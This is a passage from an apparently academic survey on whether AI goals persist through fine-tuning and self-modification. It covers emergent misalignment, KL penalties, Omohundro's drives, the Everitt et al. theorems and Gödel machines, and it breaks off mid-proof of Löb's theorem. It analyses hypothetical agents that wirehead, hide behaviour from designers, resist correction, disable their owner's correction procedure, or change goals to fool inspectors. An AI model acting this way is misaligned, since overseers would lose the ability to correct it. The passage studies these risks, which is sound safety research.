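If both kinds of answer have the same concentration c, this equals c(1 − 2p), which lowers p when p is above one half and raises it when p is below. Pretraining doesn't appear in the formula, so on this account an undesirable trait is as reversible as a desirable one. If the new data match what the model would already have produced, the two forces cancel and the model doesn't change.

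Huang and colleagues also found traces of earlier training in models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level. They trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, reversed the training until the original tone returned, then repeated the first stage. The models relearned the tone faster if the first stage had been longer. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, since the models behaved alike before relearning began. The theory assumes fairly short supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

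According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the training examples that cause the most reversion are those whose answers differ most from what the model would have predicted.

### Why some kinds of training forget less

If unfamiliar answers cause the most forgetting, a model should forget less when it learns from its own answers. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy data. The model produces several answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers usually come from another source.

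Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting on unrelated tasks, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of those abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

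To find out why, they built a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even and also recognised pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, so many different ways of answering were equally correct. They then trained the network further on digits alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' answers on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, the equivalent divergence explained 71%.

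Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.4. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of the other two, their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. If supervised training instead teaches the model to always give the less likely correct answer, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting policy. One of those conditions is that the set of possible policies is convex, which need not be true for a neural network.

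Supervised learning can preserve old abilities as well as reinforcement learning does if it uses suitable answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers also preserved old abilities about as well, while a method that used negative examples from another model did not. This counts against Song Lai and colleagues' earlier explanation that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from using wrong answers as negative examples.

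*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the same explanation. The model forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning when it generated new training answers at every pass through the data. Answers generated only once, by the original model, were not enough to produce this effect.

These studies mostly measured abilities, and a model can keep its abilities while its values change. On-policy training also doesn't guarantee that earlier behavior survives. Galozy's policies learned from their own actions throughout and still lost much of their response to the clue.

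### What a penalty on change guarantees

Developers can also penalise change explicitly. A common method is to maximise

J − βD

where J is the reward, D is the average divergence between the old and new models' answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The old model has D = 0. If the new model scores at least as well on this combined objective, then βD can't exceed the gain in reward, so

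D ≤ (gain in reward)/β

For example, if the reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and β is 10, D is at most 0.03. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given kind of answer then changes by at most √(0.03/2), or about 12 percentage points, on average over the inputs used to calculate D.

This guarantee weakens quickly for rare inputs. If some inputs make up 2% of the data, the divergence on them could reach 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a change of up to 87 percentage points. If an input never appears in the data, the penalty does not limit how much the answer to it changes.

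This could happen in the clue task. Suppose a policy's chance of choosing correctly in the rare situation falls from 95% to 50%, while its behaviour in the common situation stays the same. The new policy's divergence from the old one is 0.83 in the rare situation. Averaged over a mix of 98% common and 2% rare situations, it is only about 0.017, which is within the limit of 0.03. Over a 50/50 mix, it would be about 0.42. So a penalty protects a behaviour much better if developers calculate it on inputs where that behaviour matters.

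Penalties on changes to the weights are harder to interpret. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, penalises a change more heavily if the weight seems important for earlier tasks. But in the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and some small changes did harm while some large ones did not. The penalty that Nordenfors and Flinth used to protect a symmetry was easier to interpret, because it measured distance from the set of weights that have the symmetry exactly. Nobody can yet specify the set of weights that makes a language model honest, so the same kind of penalty cannot yet be used to protect honesty.

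A penalty also preserves whatever the old model did badly. If developers replace the reference model after every round of training, the bound applies to each round separately, so the total change can keep growing. Training on examples of the old behaviour addresses the problem more directly. In Galozy's runs, keeping the second situation in 40% of episodes preserved almost the entire distinction.

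### Whether values from pretraining last

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI still affects a model's behaviour after post-training. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with added documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

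The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. On questions covered by the added documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding good examples reduced it to 9%. Adding bad examples raised it to 51%. On questions that no added document covered, the good examples reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

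All the models then received the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model now chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model that had been trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model that had been trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

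The 25-point difference shows that pretraining can have a lasting effect, but the later training did not test that effect severely. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, not the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios, and Tice and colleagues did not try the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. They also ran each condition only once.

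The values also did not have to be introduced early. When the good examples appeared only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the final rate of bad choices was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short comments to about 10% of pretraining documents. In these comments, an assistant character judged the text by a written set of principles. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only near the end. Both models then had identical post-training.

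The model trained on the comments throughout followed the principles more closely and chose better actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding the comments late didn't improve choices in the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training to 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. The two studies used different kinds of text and different tests, so it isn't clear why their results on timing differ. Adding the comments late worked at least as well as adding them early for resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

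Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank if post-training used answers that did not match the character from pretraining. In their main experiments, the post-training answers expressed the same principles as the earlier comments. The results therefore show that early values can last when later training reinforces them, but give less reason to expect those values to survive training toward different ones. Preferences could also last for another reason, if a model recognises that it is in training and acts to keep them.

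### Broad changes after narrow training

Further training can change a model's values even when the training seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't occur when the code was secure or when the training data presented the flawed code as educational.

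Others have since reproduced it with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. The researchers then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79% and 75%, and reduced misaligned answers to 24% and 21%. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to have kept much of its internal representation of honesty, even though its behaviour had changed.

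The change is uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would become misaligned. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly reduced the broader harm while fitting the narrow data equally well.

Pretraining affects how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread, at least in a synthetic test. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) increased the share of pretraining examples with misaligned responses from 32.5% to 100%. After narrow fine-tuning, misalignment in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment.

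Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning on benign answers removed most of the misaligned behaviour. But when they trained on the misaligned data again, the behaviour came back faster than it had first appeared, especially if the original misaligned training had been longer.

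## An agent that can rewrite its own utility function

In the cases so far, a fixed update rule or the people training the learner determined how it changed. An agent with access to its own code can choose its changes, and the obvious way to judge them is by its current goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that this gives any sufficiently intelligent agent a reason to keep its goal unchanged.

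The reasoning is the same as in Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill. An agent that wants to win chess games would refuse to become a stamp collector, because its future self would win fewer games. It also has a reason to stop others from making the change. Omohundro called this tendency a drive, meaning a disposition and not a psychological mechanism, as *Instrumental succession* explains. Nick Bostrom later included the tendency in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

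According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the argument requires an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function and can predict which of its actions would alter that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and showed how it fails when an agent judges the future by the wrong function or doesn't foresee the effects of a change.

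### Actions that change the agent

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent takes an action at each step and the environment returns a percept, such as the new position on a chessboard. A utility function scores each step from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores but discounts later ones, multiplying a score that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which the agent gets if every step scores 1.

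Every action also has a second part, which selects the policy that the agent will follow at the next step:

action at step t = (what the agent does in the world, the policy for step t + 1)

In another version of the model, the second part selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. The agent can stay as it is by selecting its current policy or utility function again. The model is designed to overestimate what real agents can do, since it allows any modification at any time.

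A policy here is a rule for choosing an action after any possible history, and only a change to that rule counts as self-modification. An agent that plays better chess after a thousand games may still be following the policy it started with, because that policy already specified how to play after those games.

Rewriting an agent's utility function can change its behaviour as much as rewriting its policy. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. An agent that adopts this function will follow that policy.

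### Three ways to score the future

Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility function is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command makes the agent's utility function return 1 from then on, whatever happens on the board.

Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. It can score future actions by its present utility function or by the one it will have at the time. It can also assume that its present policy will choose those actions, or take into account that a modified policy may choose them.

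A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts which policy it will follow.

Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, and an agent that no longer cares about chess would earn 0.1. The command takes effect after the current move.

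| Agent | Value of not typing the command | Value of typing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/0.1 = 6 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.1) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. More generally, by Theorem 14, setting the utility function to 1 everywhere is optimal for a hedonistic agent after any history, because no other choice can score higher. This holds even if the agent knows it will play badly afterwards. Everitt and colleagues worry most that the agent would then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. A milder possibility is that it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down.

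The ignorant agent has no preference between successors, because swapping one for another doesn't change the value it calculates (Theorem 15). Even a disastrous successor can therefore be part of an optimal plan. Such an agent might damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. Designers could easily build an ignorant agent without meaning to, by treating it as separate from the world it acts on.

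Only the realistic agent refuses the command on principle. Theorem 16 shows that this refusal extends to every harmful modification it might ever consider.

### The induction behind Theorem 16

Let π₁ be the policy the agent starts with, and let π_t be the one in force at step t, after any number of modifications. Write Q₁(h, a) for the value of action a after history h, scored by the original utility function and with realistic foresight. If π₁ is optimal, then for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

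Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The current policy chooses an action that is exactly as good, by the original standard, as the one the original policy would have chosen.

The proof has the form described in the first section. At step 1 the claim is true because the policy in force is π₁. Now assume that π_t chooses an optimal action at step t, which includes choosing the next policy, π_{t+1}. Suppose π_{t+1} would choose badly after some possible next percept. The agent could have selected π₁ instead, which does at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, selecting π₁ would have had a higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the action at step t was optimal. The next policy must therefore choose optimally too, and the argument repeats at the following step.

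A perfect optimiser applies this standard to even the smallest flaws. Suppose a proposed successor would blunder only after an opening reply that has a probability of 0.001, and would lose 5 units of utility by doing so. The agent rejects the successor because its expected utility is 0.005 lower.

The theorem implies that the agent's choices will keep their quality, as measured by the original utility function, but not that its code will stay the same. A realistic agent might replace its program with a faster one that makes equally good moves, or break a tie between two equally good moves differently. Its later policies may also contain bad instructions for situations that can't arise.

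Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that the same is true of ignorant agents, so Hibbard's result offers little reassurance. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Everitt and colleagues assume that utilities and beliefs are modification-independent. The utility function scores what happens in the world, regardless of changes to the agent, and the agent believes that its percepts depend on its actions in the world and not on its internal code. Designers could instead add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, but it would be hard to write one that allowed only useful changes, such as faster code.

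The assumption about percepts fails if other people can read the agent's code. Suppose inspectors will shut down any agent that cares only about making paperclips, and that such an agent has one step before they arrive. By its present standard, keeping its goal yields a value of 1, from one step at full production. Adopting a more acceptable goal that halves its later output yields an expected value of 1 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.1) = 5.5. A realistic agent would therefore change its goal, because it expects the change to lead to more paperclips.

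The theorem also assumes that nothing rewrites the agent's belief function, the rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history. The agent still learns, because its predictions depend on the history so far, but it evaluates every possible successor with this one rule. If a fault altered the rule, the agent could approve a harmful successor while optimising perfectly. Proper scoring rules give a learner a reason to keep its prior, as the section on Bayesian learners explained, but this model assumes that the belief function stays fixed. The agent must also know in advance what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues say the next case to study is an agent that has to learn these effects.

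Every percept must also have a positive probability. An agent that considered some percept impossible could adopt a successor that behaves terribly after it, without lowering its expected utility. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) states that Theorem 16 holds only with probability one and that counterexamples to the stronger version are easy to find. The paper doesn't present any, and the positive-probability requirement, which it also adopts, seems to rule them out, because every finite sequence of percepts can then occur.

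Finally, an agent can keep its utility function and still defeat the function's purpose. The chess agent's function adds up the rewards it receives. A realistic agent won't edit that function, but it might edit the chess program so that the program reports a win after every move. The original function assigns 10 to this and 6 to honest play. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't exclude this.

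### Agents that fall slightly short of the best choice

No real agent optimises perfectly, so Tětek and colleagues asked what happens to one that nearly does. Their ε-optimiser chooses actions whose expected value is at most ε below the best available. They then measured how much expected value a later version of the agent might lose, counting from step t onwards and without discounting for the steps that had already passed. In the worst case, the loss is

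ε/γ^(t−1), up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ)

The formula follows from discounting. If the agent's successor will lose an amount δ from step t onwards, that loss counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. An ε-optimiser may ignore any loss worth up to ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

By contrast, if an agent perfectly optimises a utility function that is off by at most ε at every step, it never loses more than 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the two limits compare as follows.

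| Step | Greatest loss from imperfect optimisation | Greatest loss from an error in the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 |

By step 67, the imperfect optimiser may lose all the utility it could still have gained. Tětek and colleagues prove this with a simple example. At each step the agent chooses between action 1, which earns 1, and action 0, which earns nothing. Its policy chooses action 1 for the first 66 steps, selecting a new successor each time, and the successor at step 67 chooses action 0 forever. The discounted loss measured from step 1 is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted 0.01, but measured from step 67 it is the full 10.

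Rare events can do as much damage as distant ones. In another example adapted from theirs, a certain first percept has a probability of 0.001, and the agent adopts a successor that will earn nothing after it. If that percept arrives, the agent loses 9 units of future utility. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may accept it. Similarly, Galozy's policies in the previous section stopped responding to the rare clue because the failures hardly affected average reward.

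Because the agent still optimises perfectly, an error in its utility function doesn't grow. Theorem 16 applies to it, so all its successors pursue the same slightly wrong function. Suppose two actions are really worth 1 and 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may choose the worse one every time and lose 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in all. But it has no reason to adopt a successor that would do worse than that. An imperfect optimiser can make its mistake when choosing a successor, and the original limit on losses no longer applies to that successor.

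This breaks the induction. An agent that chooses the best action passes that property on to its next version, but one that chooses an action within 0.01 of the best may not. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall may grow to 0.01/0.9 = 0.0111 at the next step, then to 0.0123, and so on. The decline is faster for agents that care less about the future. With γ = 0.99, the worst case takes about 918 steps to reach its ceiling, which is 100 for that γ.

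These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would reach them. Their model limits the size of an error but doesn't specify how likely errors of each size are, and random mistakes might do far less harm than the carefully arranged ones in the proof. The comparison with an agent that can't modify itself also assumes that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice at every later step, but a fixed policy could also contain an instruction to stop working at step 67. If the agent's designers really discounted the future by 10% per step, they would have no reason at step 1 to regret the arrangement. The result matters if they care about the later steps for their own sake and use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

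A loss that stays constant can still be large. An agent that uses γ = 0.9 when the right value is 0.99 can lose about 87 of a possible 100 units from the start. The limit for utility errors is also useful only if the function is nearly right in every possible history. A function that is accurate in familiar situations but off by 0.5 in unfamiliar ones has a limit of 10, which is too high to rule out any loss.

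### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function, because they are defined as maximising it. The theorem doesn't show that an intelligent agent has to be realistic, and philosophers have recently disputed whether rationality requires an agent to be realistic.

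The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can give up its goal without being instrumentally irrational at any moment. Before the agent gives the goal up, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

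In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She paints on the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so she stops.

In the LessWrong discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall and knows she will finish it only if she keeps wanting it, yet she declines to take that necessary step. Similarly, throwing away her only brush on the first evening would be a mistake as soon as she did it.

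Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, arguing that the agent then never fails to achieve a goal it still has. The critic answered that neglecting a necessary means is what makes an agent irrational, whether or not any failure follows. This answer seems right for goals about how the world will be. Marian wants a blue wall, and the wall's colour on the second day doesn't depend on what she wants by then.

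Other critics suspected that the argument is about short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that counts only the next ten paperclips can choose either action, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make has to choose the action that leaves its goal unchanged. Rhys Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness, because an agent could look ahead using its present goal and still judge that failing at this goal won't matter once it has given the goal up.

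An agent that reasoned this way would be indifferent, like the ignorant agent, even though it would foresee everything. But its indifference might not last if it tries to minimise the number of times it fails at a goal it has at the time. If keeping a goal carries even a 5% chance of failure, giving it up is safer, so the agent has a positive reason to do so, much as the hedonistic agent has a reason to set its utility to 1. Southan denies that his argument is about satisfying goals in this sense. He claims only that giving up a goal doesn't violate instrumental rationality, and he doesn't predict what any agent will do.

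Seth Herd attributed the disagreement to different meanings of the word "goal". In his view, a goal has to work like a desire, as a mechanism that makes a system choose whatever it expects will bring the goal about. Such a system would decide against abandoning the goal. For Southan, a goal is just an end that an agent intends to bring about for its own sake. He thinks that people may have further reasons to keep their goals. Gandhi, for example, believes that murder is wrong, and an egoist who stopped pursuing his own pleasure might become worse off. A superintelligent machine might have no such beliefs and no well-being to lose.

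The two sides agree more about what to expect in practice. Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. He also found plausible another commenter's suggestion that developers will build systems that judge the future by their own current preferences, partly because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Such a system's goals would persist because of how it scores the future, and its intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee that.

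### What a stable goal costs

A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as well as it protects a good one. Suppose designers want a chess tutor that sometimes lets beginners win, but they reward the agent only for winning. It earns 0.9 per step by beating everyone. The designers notice the error and propose a new utility function, under which the agent would win only half its games. Under its present function, the change would reduce the value of its future from 9 to 5. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the correction by any method that reduces that value by less than 4, such as hiding its behaviour from the designers.

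In the model, only the agent can make changes, so Theorem 16 doesn't directly cover edits by people. But Everitt and colleagues conclude from the same reasoning that a realistic agent will resist such edits. They call the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it corrigibility. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that an edit will change its behaviour, so it would have no reason to resist, but it also wouldn't avoid damaging itself. One commenter on Southan's post believed that no one had yet found a satisfactory way to formalise an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

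Realistic agents may also remove parts of their design that their utility function doesn't value. Learning agents often need to try unfamiliar actions, and designers sometimes ensure this by making them act at random a small part of the time. Suppose the action that looks best is worth 0.8 per step, a random action is worth 0.3, and the agent acts at random on 5% of steps. The random actions then lower its expected utility by 0.025 per step, or by 0.25 over all future steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If the agent doesn't expect to learn anything worth that much, it has a reason to delete the random actions and may never discover that its view of the world is wrong. A perfectly rational Bayesian agent experiments when it expects the information to be useful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it may still explore too little.

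The same problem affects value learning, in which an agent works out its goal from experience. Suppose a household robot's utility function gives 1 for serving tea and 0 for serving coffee, and its designers have added a procedure that swaps the two scores if the owner complains. The robot evaluates the future with its current function, under which serving coffee scores 0. It therefore has a reason to disable the procedure before the owner complains, which would stop it from learning what its owner wants.

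Designers can avoid this conflict by putting the uncertainty in the robot's beliefs. The utility function gives 1 for serving whatever the owner wants, and the robot starts out believing the owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If it guesses, it expects a score of 0.5 per drink. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it expects 1. The robot has a reason to keep learning, and its utility function never has to change.

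This design still relies on a fixed rule for deciding what counts as evidence of the owner's wishes. If the rule treats silence as approval, the robot will conclude that an owner who is too polite to complain is happy with tea. It will judge any proposed change to the rule by the beliefs that the rule has produced, so it will see no reason to accept a correction. Paul Christiano suggested a system that defers to human judgement about its own prior, but this has the same problem, because the system must already have a sound way of recognising what people have decided.

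## A program that changes itself only when it has a proof

The realistic agent in the last section knew in advance what every change to itself would lead to. A real program has to find this out, either by making a change and watching the results or by trying to work them out beforehand.

In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) took the first approach. Their learner draws its actions from a table of probabilities, called its policy, and some of those actions change the table. They treat each change as a shift of inductive bias. The learner saves the old entries before every change so it can restore them. From time to time a fixed procedure, the success-story algorithm, undoes changes after which reward has not come faster.

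Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be checkpoints that mark where the surviving changes begin, oldest first. The algorithm undoes the most recent changes until

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The learner must have earned reward faster since the first checkpoint than over its whole life, and faster still since each later checkpoint. Suppose it had earned 10 units of reward by a checkpoint at step 100, 30 by another at step 200, and 45 by step 300. It has earned 0.15 per step since the second checkpoint, which is lower than the 0.175 per step since the first, so the algorithm undoes the changes made after step 200. The earlier changes stay for now because 0.175 is higher than the lifetime average of 0.15.

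At each check, the algorithm undoes changes until the inequality holds, and in the worst case it undoes them all. The inequality therefore holds after every check in any environment. This guarantee is about the learner's history and does not protect any particular bias.

In one experiment, the learner searched for short programs that would steer it to as many as seven goals in a maze, with harder goals added over time. After each success, it raised the probability of the instructions it had used. With the success-story algorithm, the search took 873,000 steps in total instead of 1.82 million, and 63 changes were in force at the end instead of 996. After finding the fifth goal, for example, the learner favoured the shortest program for reaching it so strongly that it had trouble finding the sixth. When too little reward followed, the algorithm undid some of the changes, which made the sixth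 goal easier to find.

In another experiment, one of the learner's instructions could raise the probability of any instruction, including itself, so the learner could change how it modified itself. It made about 500,000 such changes, and about 200 were still in effect at the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues kept every probability from falling below 0.001, so no instruction could disappear permanently. The learner could not change this floor or the procedure for undoing changes, although it could influence when the next check took place.

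The algorithm has only one observation of each change, the average reward since the learner made it. If the environment starts giving more reward for unrelated reasons, useless changes will survive. If reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, the algorithm will undo even changes that slowed the fall, and Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the algorithm makes little sense in such environments. It also can't undo a change that destroys the learner, such as one that makes a robot drive off a cliff.

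### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that works out the consequences first. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
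- which inputs count as reward, and what each computation or action costs
- what the designers know about the environment, which may be only a range of possibilities
- arithmetic, logic and probability
- the machine's initial contents, including its own program
- the utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The program can contain a description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own code. It can also read part of its memory and use what it finds there in its proofs, so it can learn from its inputs.

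The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of a "target theorem" about it:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

Here u is the expected utility. The time t₁ must be slightly in the future, because the machine takes a moment to check that it has the right theorem. If it finds a proof in time, it hands control to the new program at t₁, and the new program can overwrite everything else, including the proof searcher.

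If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 if it never changed again, and 110 if it switched to program A now and stayed with it. If it waited, it would soon find program B and earn 130 in all. A greedy machine would compare 110 with 100 and switch to A, but the Gödel machine must compare 110 with 130, so it keeps searching. But if A left the proof searcher in place, the machine might be able to switch to A now and to B later and earn 135, in which case A would pass.

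### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves in Theorem 4.1 that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem is already this claim. "Globally optimal" is a strong phrase for a comparison between two options. The theorem doesn't account for much better programs that might exist but that the searcher would never find or never prove anything about.

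Critics asked Schmidhuber what prevents a later rewrite from doing damage once the first has replaced the proof searcher. He answered that the utility of the first rewrite includes the effects of all later rewrites it makes possible, so the program would not accept a rewrite that led to a destructive one.

Almost nothing in the original machine has to persist. It might replace its axioms with theorems it has derived from them, to save time. It might change its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one, as in the last section's example of a paperclip maker that expects an inspection. If the best possible behaviour is to press a lever forever, it might delete the proof searcher to press faster. At the outset, the machine has to prove that each of these changes is better according to its original utility function, but the later program need not contain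 that function.

The proof guarantees an improvement only if the axioms it relies on are true. Inconsistent axioms imply every statement, including that any rewrite is an improvement. Consistent axioms can also be false. Suppose they state that a lever will give one unit of reward per press forever, when in fact it wears out after a year. The machine could prove that it should delete everything except the lever-pressing routine, and it would then have no way to recover when the lever failed. The success-story algorithm would at least detect that reward had slowed. Schmidhuber stresses that a Gödel machine can reason about uncertainty, since its axioms can describe probabilities and its theorems can concern expected values. But those axioms could still leave out the true possibility, as a Bayesian's prior can.

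The machine must also ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. In such an environment, the machine would keep its starting program forever, however bad it was.

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The searcher runs many proof-writing programs and gives each a share of time according to its probability, which starts out lower for longer programs. With ten possible instructions, a proof-writing program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Marcus Hutter's earlier designs had a similar problem, and their proof searcher could never change. Schmidhuber's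 machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to be faster if it found a proof that the change was useful. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the recent Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs.

Schmidhuber seems too optimistic in suggesting that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they lead to are good. The machine therefore has to infer "this rewrite will be good" from "my successor will have a proof that this rewrite is good", and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes that inference difficult.

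### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that can express ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", and Prov(A) for the sentence, in T's own language, that says T proves A. Anyone who trusts T believes that if T proves A, then A is true. Löb's theorem says that T can prove this about a particular sentence only if it can already prove the sentence:

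if T ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then T ⊢ A

The proof uses a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then A". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the steps, which in words are:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then A", because that is what L says.
2. T also proves that it proves L, since it can check the proof.
3. Combining these, T proves A. So if T proves L, then T proves A, and T itself can carry out this reasoning.
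4. By assumption, T proves that if T proves A, then A is true. So T proves "if T proves L, then A".
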